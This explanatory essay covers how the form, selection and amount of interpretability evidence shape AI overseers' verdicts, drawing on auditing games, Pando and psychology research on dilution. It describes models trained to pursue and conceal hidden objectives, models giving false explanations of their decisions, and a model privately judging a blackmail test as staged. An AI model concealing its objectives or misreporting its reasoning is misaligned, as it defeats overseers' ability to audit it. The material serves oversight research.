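# How the form and amount of interpretability evidence affect overseers' judgments

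## What is evidence from inside a model, and who has to judge it?

A large language model turns text into numbers, passes them through a stack of layers, and turns the result back into text. For every token (a word or a piece of a word), each layer produces one long list of numbers called activations. These lists can hold information that the finished text lacks, such as a guess about who the user is or an answer computed well before the model writes it. Interpretability research develops tools to read this information.

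Safety work now uses readings of a model's internals as evidence. A model can pass every test of its behaviour and still have a fault that the tests didn't trigger, so whoever decides on its release has a reason to look inside. The overseer is the person or AI model that must judge another model, often with less ability or knowledge than that model has. Internal evidence comes from a model's activations or weights (the fixed numbers that training leaves behind) rather than from its inputs and outputs. A tool converts these into something legible, a person or a program chooses what to pass on, and the overseer sees only that. The verdict can therefore depend on how the evidence was converted and selected, as well as on the model.

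### What the tools show

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits an activation into features, a few of which are active at any token. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes features as "virtual neurons", which researchers interpret by looking at the texts that activate them. Each feature then gets a short label, usually from another AI model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) includes the label "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". The label is a hypothesis about the feature, so an overseer who reads it is relying on an inference from the measurement.

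The logit lens takes a model's last step, which uses a matrix to score every word in the vocabulary, and applies it to an earlier layer. The result is a list of words the computation is heading towards. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, gave an AI auditor the top five words and their scores at four layers of a small Google model. For a passage about legal duties, an invented entry might list "must", "required", "ensure", "comply" and "duty" at layer 18 for the word "shall". Yoo warned the auditor that such words do not show what the model finally predicts.

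Gradient attribution estimates how much each earlier part of the input or computation contributed to a chosen output. It uses the gradient, the rate at which the output would change if that part changed slightly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a rigged calculator that returned 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the conflict. The attribution graph showed an "ends in 91" feature, computed before the calculator ran, outweighing an "ends in 92" feature. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) also uses gradients, to rank the earlier steps behind an AI agent's action, but takes them from small substitute models because auditors often cannot access the internals of the model that acted. Such scores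 are strictly evidence about the substitute, although they look like internal evidence about the agent.

Steering adds a chosen list of numbers to a model's activations while it writes, and the overseer compares the altered response with the normal one. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 normally finished the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered it from rabbits towards mice, one completion was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". A steered response is evidence about a modified model, so the overseer has to infer from it how the unmodified model works.

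An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about the activations of another model, the target. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues gave the oracle a question alongside a row of placeholder tokens and added the target's activations at those placeholders. When the target played Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without writing it, the oracle answered "tree". Their oracles were not trained to express uncertainty and often answered when confidence was low, so a guess can look the same as a good reading. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) raises the further problem that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that text, which gives the overseer no information beyond the transcript.

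A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in prose without being asked a question. One model writes the description, a second rebuilds the activation from the description alone, and training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate rebuilding. In a simulated test where Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer, the model never mentioned a test in its written reasoning, but the NLA description included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". NLA descriptions also contain invented details. The description for the carrot couplet quoted a phrase about "my white jacket" that is not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across several tokens and put little weight on single details.

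SAE labels and logit lens words stay fairly close to the measurement but leave most of the interpreting to the overseer. Oracles and NLAs produce readable sentences, but a second language model has already done the interpreting and can be wrong.

### Who judges, and what they decide

The first people to read this evidence are usually researchers at the company that built the model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the company used NLAs in audits of Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. These researchers often have to decide what is causing a problem. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. The NLA text repeatedly mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and researchers then found faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

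A company's safety board instead decides whether to release the model, delay it or restrict its use. Regulators and outside auditors may have to decide whether a company's claim about its model has adequate support. Both tend to receive the evidence in a report and can seldom rerun the tool themselves. Yoo's work starts from the problem of how they can tell whether an audit report used the right evidence for its claim.

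AI models also act as overseers, partly because there can be too much evidence for people to read. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so applying it to every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce about five million tokens of prose. Safety researchers are most concerned with the case where a weaker, trusted model judges a stronger one, but most published experiments use a stronger model to judge a weaker one. Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to audit versions of the older Llama 3.3 70B. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to make predictions about Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-8B, both far less capable. These results are only indirect evidence about how a weak overseer would perform.

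### Auditing games

In ordinary use, nobody knows the right verdict on a model, so an overseer's judgment can't be scored. An auditing game makes scoring possible by planting a known fault. In Anthropic's 2025 version, researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents describing 52 fictional errors in reward models, the AI graders that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors and to conceal why. The resulting model would add chocolate to an omelette because, according to the documents, graders reward chocolate in recipes. It also exploited the five errors it had never practised, so the researchers attributed all the behaviours to one hidden objective. Four teams who did not know the fault investigated the model and wrote reports, which were graded by the researchers who had planted it. Three of the teams found the objective.

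To learn what a tool contributes, an experimenter also needs to know how accurate overseers are without it. Karvonen and colleagues use a transcript-only baseline, which is the accuracy of an overseer who sees only the model's visible inputs and outputs. The tool's contribution is any accuracy it adds to this baseline.

A planted fault may be easier or harder to find than a natural one, and the way it was planted affects the difficulty. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 19 small models with planted quirks in *How to train your model organism*. The logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their original general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76), so part of a tool's score in a game may reflect how the model was trained.

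A planted fault from *AuditBench* will be the running example. An auditor receives a chat model called PRISM-4 and must decide whether it has a hidden bias against AI regulation. The faulty version expresses scepticism when a conversation turns to specific legislation, and it was trained not to disclose this. SAE readings on general questions, such as what the model is not allowed to say, show features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. A biased model might well produce these features, but so might a neutral model trained on a lot of policy writing. How relevant an item of evidence looks is therefore separate from its likelihood ratio, which measures how far it favours one possibility over the other.

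### From measurement to verdict

The path from model to verdict has three stages. First, someone runs the model on a set of prompts and applies a tool to the activations. Someone then turns the readings into an evidence package by choosing which items the overseer will see, along with their wording, order, labels and caveats. Finally, the overseer reads the package and gives a verdict, which may be a yes or no, a probability, a list of suspected faults or a written report.

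The middle stage involves more judgment than its position in the pipeline suggests. For the SAE readings on PRISM-4, Sheshadri and colleagues took the 50 strongest features at every token across 50 prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed features about punctuation, formatting and the like, then scored how well the remaining features at each token fitted a common theme, and the program dropped every token that scored below 0.4. Haiku's scoring instructions were to reject features about AI systems as such. This is a sensible way to remove features about being an assistant, but it comes close to discarding the relevant evidence when the suspected bias concerns AI. Karvonen and colleagues, also working with SAEs, let the overseer pick up to 32 tokens per request and returned the 15 strongest features at each. The two overseers would see quite different features even if the activations were identical.

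A packager can vary six things:

- Selection. The package on PRISM-4 could contain only the regulation features, or also the unrelated features that were just as active.
- Amount. Yoo's packages ran from about 3 items on average, all extracts from the text under review, to about 23 when internal evidence joined them.
- Form. The same activation can appear as a score, a word list, a feature label or a paragraph.
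- Order. The regulation features can open the package or follow forty others.
- Labels and caveats. "Criticism of government" and "political commentary" could both describe one feature, and only the first sounds like a fault.
- A conclusion. The package can state that the model is probably biased, or leave that to the overseer.

Yoo's experiment shows how to study such choices. It held the text, the marking scheme and the auditor fixed and changed only the package. The ten versions of the package differ in selection, amount, form and labelling, but none isolates the effect of order or supplies a conclusion.

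### Scoring the verdicts

Suppose an experimenter gives an overseer 200 models, 100 with the bias against regulation and 100 without. Rejecting a biased model is a hit. Rejecting a sound one is a false alarm. Two different properties of the overseer determine these rates. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the overseer tells faulty cases from sound ones. The criterion, c, is how much sign of a fault the overseer requires before rejecting. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate,

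d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve (0.5 becomes 0, and 0.84 becomes about 1). The formulas assume that the overseer's impressions of faulty and of sound models follow two bell curves of equal width. A d′ of zero means guessing. A c of zero means no leaning either way, and lower values mean readier rejection.

Here are invented results for three packages:

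| Package | Hits (of 100) | False alarms (of 100) | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 10 | 75% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| B | 90 | 40 | 75% | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| C | 98 | 48 | 75% | 2.10 | −1.00 |

Accuracy is the same with A, B and C. With B, the overseer catches 30 more biased models than with A but also rejects 30 more sound ones, and so is more suspicious but no better at telling the models apart. With C, the overseer is better at telling them apart, but rejects models so readily that accuracy doesn't rise. A company that fears releasing a biased model would choose differently among the three from one that fears scrapping good ones.

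Real data show the same thing. Karvonen and colleagues asked an AI overseer whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. When the overseer also read NLA prose, its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that did not. If a correct prediction of change counts as a hit, d′ barely moved (from 1.26 to 1.21) while c rose from about 0.02 to 0.27, so the prose mostly made the overseer more reluctant to predict a change. The same work includes a starker case, in which models predicted their own behaviour. Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B were each right half the time, although the first answered yes to almost every question and the second answered no.

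Accuracy misleads further when faults are rare. If 5 models in 100 are faulty, an overseer who approves them all is 95% accurate.

Calculating d′ or c requires sound models in the test, and many auditing games have none. All 56 models in *AuditBench* have a planted fault, so the benchmark measures how often an auditor succeeds but not how often the auditor would accuse a sound model (the false-alarm rate). The auditor has to name the specific fault within ten guesses, which makes suspecting every model a less effective strategy. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) includes both sound and flawed models. Both kinds answer queries in the same format, so the auditor cannot use the format to tell them apart.

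## What makes a piece of evidence worth showing?

The value of the SAE readings on PRISM-4 as evidence depends on how much more often biased models produce such readings than sound models do, not on how relevant the readings look. The likelihood ratio measures this property, called diagnosticity, by dividing the probability of a reading if the model is biased by its probability if the model is sound.

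### How far one item should move a judgment

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In an invented example, an overseer thinks, before seeing any readings, that one in ten models of this kind is biased (odds of 1 to 9). A strong "criticism of government" feature appears in 80% of biased models and 10% of unbiased ones, so its likelihood ratio is 8. When the feature appears in PRISM-4, the odds that the model is biased rise to 8 to 9, a probability of 47%.

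A ratio above 1 supports the suspicion of bias, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves the odds unchanged. In *Pseudodiagnosticity Revisited*, Crupi, Tentori and Lombardi (2009) caution that a highly diagnostic item can still leave an initially improbable hypothesis improbable, for example at 47%, and that an item can be strong evidence even when it is rare under both hypotheses. A feature that appears in 8% of biased models and 1% of sound ones has the same ratio of 8, while one that appears in 95% of both has a ratio of 1, even if its label sounds alarming.

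Adding twenty items with a ratio of 1 to the package leaves the overseer's answer at 47%, because each item multiplies the odds by 1. In practice, people often do change their minds when given such padding, a tendency psychologists call the dilution effect.

Redundant items can lead an overseer to count the same evidence twice. Suppose the package also includes an NLA description of the same activation, and the description mentions hostility to government rules. An overseer who treats it as new evidence with a ratio of 8 reaches odds of 64 to 9, or 88%, which is far too high. The overseer can multiply the ratios only if the items are conditionally independent, meaning that one item gives no information about the other once you know whether the model is biased. Otherwise the overseer has to estimate how probable the second item is given the first. A sound model that shows the feature because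 it trained on a lot of policy writing will very probably yield the matching description too, so the second ratio is close to 1 and the correct probability stays near 47%.

Crupi and colleagues discuss someone trying to remember which of two streets a friend lives on. The friend's house has a swimming pool and a garage. Houses with pools tend to have garages on any street, so the garage adds less evidence about the street than it would on its own.

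Packages of internal evidence are prone to this error because SAEs, the logit lens, oracles and NLAs can all read the same activations. Agreement between them makes it less likely that one tool misread the activation, but it doesn't help explain why the activation is there.

### Why free evidence can't hurt an ideal judge

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an ideal judge never expects to do worse by looking at evidence that is free to obtain. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) finds earlier versions of this result in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

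For example, suppose a safety board has 100 models like PRISM-4, of which 10 are biased. Releasing a biased model causes a loss of 5 units, and holding back a sound one causes a loss of 1. Without readings, the board has to treat all the models alike. It releases them all, because that loses 50 units and holding them all would lose 90. With readings, the board sees the "criticism of government" feature in 8 of the biased models and 9 of the sound ones. It holds those 17 and releases the other 83. It loses 9 units on the nine sound models it holds and 10 on the two biased models it releases, for a total of 19.

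In general, write f(j, k) for the expected payoff that action j earns from the cases where the evidence turns out to be k. Good's proof rests on the inequality

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

On the left, the judge sees the result and then picks the best action for it, while on the right the judge must pick one action for all results. The two sides are equal when the same action is best whatever the result. For instance, if the two errors are equally bad for the board, it should release a model whether the chance of bias is 10% or 47%, so the reading has no value to it.

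Ahmed and Salow stress in *Don't Look Now* that the theorem's guarantee holds only on average, so a tip about a particular horse race can still mislead. Evidence also counts as "free" only if using it takes no time or attention, which rules out five million tokens of NLA prose that an overseer has to read.

Ahmed and Salow also argue that the theorem can fail when observation is inexact. Their example is a clock with one hand and sixty unmarked positions, which a person can read only to within one position either way. If the hand points to 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of the three are even, so the person leans towards "even" and is wrong. If the hand points to an even position, the person leans towards "odd" and is wrong again. Someone who can bet 60 cents on odd or even, for a prize of a dollar, does better not to look, because a glance would lead them to take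 the bet and lose. They can't correct for this by picking the middle of the range, because they can't tell exactly which range the glance left open. Philosophers disagree about whether this describes the case correctly. If it does, the harm comes from a limit on what the judge can perceive, even though the judge reasons perfectly.

Other failures come from how judges process what they see. Ahmed and Salow mention John Geanakoplos's list of these failures, which includes forgetfulness, wishful thinking and taking a signal at face value. The last matters a great deal for evidence packages. If a packager searches thousands of features and passes on the three that concern regulation, an ideal judge asks how often the same search would turn up three such features in a sound model. An overseer who doesn't know or think about the search will treat the three as much stronger evidence than they are.

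So if overseers do worse over many cases when they receive extra evidence that takes no time or effort to read, the cause has to be some limit in how they perceive, remember or combine it. A packager can therefore justify leaving out a diagnostic item only by the overseer's limits or by the time and effort needed to read it.

### Checking only one side

A likelihood ratio compares how well an item of evidence fits one hypothesis with how well it fits the rival. People often check only one of the two, a habit called pseudodiagnosticity. In *The influence of feedback and diagnostic data on pseudodiagnosticity*, Doherty, Schiavo and colleagues (1981) asked students which of two islands a pot with a wide mouth and a curved handle came from. Students chose two percentages to uncover, each showing how common one feature was on one island. On Coral Island, 61% of pots had wide mouths and 52% had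 curved handles. A student who uncovered those two figures would think the pot fitted Coral Island well. On Shell Island the figures were 66% and 58%, so both features favoured Shell.

Each student did four such problems and learned the right answer after each one. In the last round, 67% of the control group still uncovered figures that they couldn't compare, and all of them named an island anyway. Lucky guesses reinforced the habit. All 41 students who chose badly in the third round but named the right island chose badly again in the fourth. Another group had to uncover a third figure each time, which completed a comparison. By the last round, 71% of that group chose comparable figures, against 33% of the control group, but overseers of real models seldom get this kind of practice.

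Layout strongly affects whether people consider a feature's rate under the rival hypothesis. *On people's understanding of the diagnostic implications of probabilistic data* (Doherty, Chadwick and colleagues, 1996) reviews experiments in which people saw each feature's rates under both hypotheses side by side and mostly picked the features that best separated the two. When people had to request the rate under the rival hypothesis, few did. In one of these experiments, only 11 of 65 advanced medical students requested it on both diagnosis problems.

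In one of the 1996 experiments, 62 students did something close to a packager's job. They were told that a creature was a Glom and not a Fizo, and saw what percentage of each species had each of the creature's four traits. They then chose four of the eight percentages to convince a sceptical colleague that it was a Glom. Together they chose 172 percentages about Gloms and 76 about Fizos, and 32 of the students didn't include both species' percentages for any trait, so their colleague couldn't have calculated a likelihood ratio.

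Crupi and colleagues deny that the standard experiments reveal a mistake. Suppose a doctor thinks diseases A and B are equally likely, sees two symptoms, and knows only that 65% of patients with A have the first one. If the three missing rates could be anything from 0 to 100%, the patient already has a 57% chance of having A. By their calculation, learning A's rate for the second symptom would raise the doctor's chance of a correct diagnosis by 8.4 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for learning B's rate for the first symptom. This is because the doctor already favours A, so a surprisingly low rate for A would change the diagnosis the most. When the known rate is 35%, learning B's rate would help more, and most participants in an earlier experiment did switch to asking about B.

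This is a good defence of people who must choose what to look up while knowing nothing about the missing figures. It doesn't cover the Glom experiment, where students could see every figure and still left out the comparison. Those students, however, were trying to persuade someone rather than to find something out.

An evidence package should report how often a feature appears in biased and in sound test models. The report on PRISM-4, for example, could print both rates next to the feature "criticism of government". Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), a method from intelligence work, similarly scores each item of evidence against every hypothesis. This is difficult because someone has to build or find the sound models first.

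### Pando: do tools add anything the model wouldn't tell you?

A tool can appear to reveal a hidden rule that the auditor could have learned by asking the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder. To control for it, they trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, to answer yes or no according to a planted rule.

Each input describes a car, a film or a request to an AI system in ten fields, such as price, colour and mileage. The rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of these fields. A one-field rule might be to buy a car only if it does 32 miles per gallon or less. A third of the models learned to explain their answers with the true rule, a third with a false rule about unrelated fields, and the rest learned to answer without explaining.

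An AI overseer then saw ten inputs with the model's answers and, in most conditions, one other kind of evidence about those inputs. GPT-5.1 wrote down the rule it inferred, and GPT-4.1 applied that rule to 90 new inputs. The score is the share of the model's answers to the new inputs that GPT-4.1 predicted correctly.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add. Let D be the ten examples, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. Let Acc* be the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the evidence listed. Then

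0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The term I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already has the examples, the explanation and the new input. The left inequality is Good's result applied to accuracy, and it holds because the best predictor can always ignore the tool. The right inequality holds because a tool can raise accuracy only by shifting the predicted probability of a yes, and Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits the size of that shift by the information the tool carries. A tool that carries 0.02 nats of information (about 0.03 bits) can raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. The tool cannot raise accuracy at all if the model's explanation already gives the whole rule.

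These are the average accuracies, in per cent, each with a margin of error of about two points:

| Evidence added to the ten examples | No explanation trained | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (transcript-only baseline) | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching (RelP) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
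| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Words closest to the activation | 74.6 | 73.5 | 75.1 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Program that votes among trees, no internals | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

RelP is gradient attribution with modified rules for passing scores back through the layers. Circuit tracing produces a graph of the features that connect the input to the answer.

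Asking the model worked best when its explanations were true. When they were false, the overseer over-relied on them. It did slightly worse with the explanation than without it, and it named the false rule's fields more often than chance would predict (21.8% against 15.2%). Among the tools, only RelP and gradient attribution beat the baseline in every column.

The tree-voting program generated 200,000 possible trees, discarded those that didn't fit the ten examples, and let the rest vote on each new input. It roughly matched gradient attribution, and with false explanations it came within 0.2 points of RelP. Although the program had the advantage of being designed for tree rules, its score shows that GPT-5.1 didn't extract all the useful information in the ten examples. Part of RelP's benefit may therefore have come from helping GPT-5.1 use the transcript, rather than from adding information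 the transcript lacked.

RelP was much better at showing which fields mattered than at improving predictions. Zhong and colleagues scored the fields named in each inferred rule with F1, which penalises both wrong and missing fields. In models without explanations, RelP raised F1 from 61.6 to 78.4, while accuracy rose by only 4.7 points. The overseer still had to work out the cut-off values from ten examples. RelP's value also depended on the overseer's other evidence. With three examples instead of ten, its lead over the baseline grew to about 10 points in models with false explanations or none.

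### Reading the decision or reading the topic

Most of the tools seem to have failed because their output described what the input was about rather than what decided the answer. To test this on 80 of the car models, Zhong and colleagues computed a score for each field from each tool's output. For SAEs, for example, they added up the activity of all features whose labels mention the field. They then worked out what the scores depended on.

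Whether a field was in the hidden rule accounted for 56% of the variation in RelP scores, 19% for plain gradients, 2% for the logit lens, and 2% or less for the various SAE scores. Another 47% of the variation in logit lens scores came from the identity of the field, because some fields scored high in every model whatever its rule. A logit lens or SAE score is therefore about equally probable whether or not the field is in the rule, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Given one case where a field was in the rule and one where it wasn't, RelP scored the field higher in the case where it was in the rule 90% of the time on average. For SAEs and the logit lens, the figure was about 50%, which is chance.

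One of the models output "yes" for used cars and "no" for new ones. For a used BMW, RelP scored the car's condition highest, just ahead of its price. A list of SAE features for the same car included "describing condition", but features for the BMW brand and for specific car models scored higher. All the labels were true of the car, but the list didn't show which one determined the answer.

PRISM-4 presents a similar risk, since regulation features would be active in almost any model discussing regulation. The readings in the running example are better evidence because they come from general questions that don't mention the subject. In Pando, every field appears in every input, so knowing the topic could never help. But a readout of the topic can be highly diagnostic when the fault is something missing from the transcript, such as the secret word in the game of Taboo.

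The form and amount of evidence also varied between tools. With RelP and gradients, the overseer received a score for each field and a note that high-scoring fields were more likely to be in the rule. With the logit lens, it received 50 words for each of 26 layers, and with circuit tracing, up to about 200,000 tokens. The accuracy table therefore reflects both what the tools measured and how their results were presented. The analysis of field scores doesn't have this problem because it involves no overseer, and it suggests that the content was the main weakness. A partial test of the effect of amount was inconclusive. Keeping only the SAE features with relevant keywords, which cut the list from about 520 to 137 in one example, raised accuracy by 1.3 to 3.3 points, less than the margins of error.

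### Can better packaging help?

Zhong and colleagues next had a coding agent, Claude Code, try to improve the package and the overseer's instructions. It tested 78 versions over about 25 hours, starting from one that combined gradient scores with the model's own explanation. In its best version, the agent used RelP scores, added simple candidate rules that a program had fitted to the ten examples, and told GPT-5.1 to check its rule against every example. It also listed only the four highest-scoring fields for each input instead of all ten.

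The final version beat RelP alone by 2.0 points on the kind of car models used in the search, by 1.4 on the other two scenarios and by 0.8 on models with false explanations. Most of these gains are within the margins of error. The layout was made more compact in the same step that shortened the model's explanation from 20 tokens to 10, so the effect of the layout alone is unknown. The agent also tried SAE features, attention weights and other internal signals, and discarded them all.

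Instructions can discourage an overseer from using the evidence. In one case, the hidden rule used colour, horsepower and drivetrain, and horsepower ranked second of the ten fields in the evidence package. But GPT-5.1 was instructed to start simple and add complexity only if needed. It settled on a rule that used only colour and drivetrain, and predicted 75% of the answers correctly.

### How far Pando generalises

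Zhong and colleagues argue that tools which fail on small models with simple rules are unlikely to succeed in a real audit. This is convincing for the overseer's task, since the fields have names and the right answer is never in doubt, but less so for the tools. The SAEs were made for the original Gemma, and training a model on one narrow rule may change it in ways that their features don't capture. Mixing general text into the training should keep a model closer to the original. This didn't help, but it was tested only on car models with rules of up to three fields. SAE labels may also be better suited to describing a bias against regulation than a cut-off of 32 miles per gallon.

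The overseer could not choose its own inputs, whereas a real auditor would do so to follow up a suspicion. It was also far more capable than the models it judged, as in most such experiments. Pando did not test weaker overseers or people. A weaker overseer might get less out of RelP's scores, or might gain more from a package with some of the reasoning already done.

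## Do people judge better when they are given more evidence?

Good's theorem shows that an ideal judge never expects to do worse by reading free evidence, but it doesn't show this for real people. Psychologists have tested people directly since the 1960s, usually by giving a judge more and more items about the same case and recording how often the judge was right and how confident they felt.

### Confidence grows faster than accuracy

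Stuart Oskamp reported the best-known early experiment in *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965). His 32 judges, who ranged from clinical psychologists to undergraduates, read a four-part file on one man's life. After each part, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about him and rated their confidence. From the first part to the last, average confidence rose from 33% to 53%, while accuracy rose only from 26% to 28%. Guessing would have scored 20%. Because accuracy stayed so close to guessing, the file may have contained little that helped answer the questions. If so, the experiment shows that people gain confidence from uninformative material, but not that they fail to use good evidence.

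Horse racing is a better test, since past performance does help to predict results. *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy* (Slovic, 1973) describes an experiment with eight expert handicappers, who predict how horses will finish. Each looked through 88 variables, such as the jockey's record and the weight the horse would carry, and chose the 5, 10, 20 and 40 he would most like to have. He then ranked the top five horses in each of 40 disguised past races, once with each set of variables.

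On average, the handicappers were as accurate with 5 items as with 40. Three got worse with more information, two got better and three stayed about the same, but all eight grew more confident. The more information they had, the more their rankings changed when they judged the same race again. This inconsistency may explain why accuracy did not improve, because random variation in how a judge combines 40 items can cancel out the benefit of the extra items. The design also favoured short lists, because each handicapper received his preferred 5 items first and the later ones had less to add.

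Later work with more cases found a small gain in accuracy. In *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008) asked college football experts to predict games between unnamed teams, starting with 6 statistics per team and ending with 30. Accuracy rose from 63% to 67% and confidence from 68% to 79%, so overconfidence grew from 5 to 12 percentage points, according to figures in psychologist Art Markman's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (The Health Care Blog, 2011). Tsai and colleagues suggest that people don't allow for the mental limits that stop them from using the extra information well.

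In all three experiments, the same person judged the same case repeatedly, so some of the added confidence could have come from the repetition. *The illusion of knowledge* (Hall, Ariss and Todorov, 2007) avoided this problem by comparing separate groups. All participants predicted basketball games from the teams' win records and half-time scores, and half also saw the teams' names. Seeing the names made fans more confident but less accurate, partly because they paid less attention to the better evidence and bet on familiar teams that were less likely to win. When real money was at stake, fans who saw the names earned less than those who didn't.

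### Heuer's advice to intelligence analysts

In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), the CIA analyst Richards Heuer applies these findings to intelligence work. He argues that once experienced analysts have the minimum they need for an informed judgment, more information generally makes them more confident but no more accurate. He infers this from evidence about other experts, namely handicappers, clinicians, doctors and stock analysts. He selected the experiments for their relevance to intelligence, and he admits in his preface that psychologists may find the result oversimplified.

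The book's fifth chapter, the CIA's *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), explains when new information should help. It separates four types, which a reviewer of PRISM-4 might meet as follows:

- More detail on something already considered, such as another fifty tokens where the "criticism of government" feature is active.
- Facts about other variables that have little influence on the judgment, such as features for cookery or French grammar.
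- A better value for an important variable, such as a correction showing that the tool misread the feature's strength.
- Information about which variables matter and how they relate, such as how often the feature appears in sound models.

Heuer argues that accuracy depends mostly on the last two, while the first two make up most of what analysts receive. Analysts become more confident when a large body of data seems to support a conclusion, even when the data adds almost nothing to the case for that conclusion.

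Experts also misjudge which items they use. The CIA chapter describes an experiment in which stock analysts predicted the growth of 50 securities and then explained how they had weighed each variable. A statistical model fitted to their predictions described their reasoning more accurately than their own explanations did. They overestimated how much minor factors affected their answers and underestimated the effect of a few major ones. Similarly, a reviewer who approves PRISM-4 after reading 300 feature labels could sincerely report considering them all when three of them determined the verdict. To find out which items affected the verdict, an experimenter has to change the package and see whether the verdict changes.

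### The dilution effect

Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Richard Lemley showed in 1981 that irrelevant details can weaken the effect of a relevant one. People who learned that a student studied 3 or 31 hours a week made confident guesses about the student's grades. When they also learned details that other people had rated as useless for guessing grades, such as how many plants the student kept, their guesses moved towards the average.

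Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, repeated this with 160 undergraduates. They told the students that the average grade was about 3.0 and that they could ignore any of the information. Students who knew only the hours of study predicted a grade 0.575 points from the average. Those who also read irrelevant details about "Robert", such as that he was cheerful and played tennis, predicted a grade only 0.315 points away. The extra details removed almost half the effect of study hours.

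Other students expected to explain their impressions in a recorded interview. For them, the distance fell from 0.62 to 0.11. In their written thoughts, they worked hard to find meaning in the irrelevant details. One took Robert's cheerfulness as a sign of superficiality, and another thought that never dating anyone for more than two months suggested emotional instability. Being accountable also made students respond more strongly to additional relevant details, so it increased their use of all the information without helping them tell which details were relevant.

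*Mitigating the dilution effect in auditors judgments using a frequency response mode* (Eilifsen et al., 2017) reviews experiments in which financial auditors showed the dilution effect, where irrelevant information weakens the influence of relevant evidence, whether or not they were accountable. Audit managers and partners were less susceptible than senior auditors, who rank below them.

### How averaging produces dilution

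One would expect dilution if judges averaged their impressions of each item of evidence, instead of combining independent items by multiplying their likelihood ratios.

In the earlier example, the overseer began with a 10% suspicion that PRISM-4 was biased, and the "criticism of government" feature raised it to 47%. Now add twenty irrelevant features. Each would leave the overseer at 10% if it were the only evidence, so an averaging overseer arrives at

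(47 + 20 × 10) / 21 ≈ 12%

when the correct answer is still 47%. Evidence that points the right way can have the same effect. A second, independent feature with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 should raise the suspicion from 47% to 57%. By itself that feature would justify only 14%, so the averaging overseer goes down to about 31%.

*Dilution Effects in Perceptual Information Integration* (Hotaling, Cohen and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment by James Shanteau (1975) in which participants' estimates can be compared with the correct answer. Box A held 70% white beads and 30% red, and box B held the reverse. An experimenter drew beads from one box, putting each one back before drawing the next, and participants estimated the probability that it was box A. A white bead and a red bead cancel out, so after two whites, each further pair of one white and one red should have left the estimate unchanged.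 The averaging column below scores each white bead as 70% and each red bead as 30%.

| Beads drawn so far | Correct answer | Averaging judge | Participants' mean estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 white | 84.5% | 70% | 69.3% |
| 3 white, 1 red | 84.5% | 60% | 64.0% |
| 4 white, 2 red | 84.5% | 56.7% | 60.6% |

The participants' estimates were too cautious from the start, and each uninformative pair moved them further from the correct value. The estimates fell as the averaging judge's did, but less steeply.

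If every package has the same amount of padding, averaging lowers the overseer's suspicion of all models but keeps them in the same order. An overseer who rejects above a fixed level of suspicion would approve more models, which changes the criterion (c) but not sensitivity (d′). Sensitivity falls when packages differ in length. The averaging overseer's suspicion is 12% for a model with the strong feature and twenty irrelevant ones, and 18% for a model with a single weak feature (a ratio of 2), when the correct figures are 47% and 18%.

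Averaging is sometimes the right method, for example when several tools read the same activation and their outputs amount to repeated measurements.

### Is dilution always a mistake?

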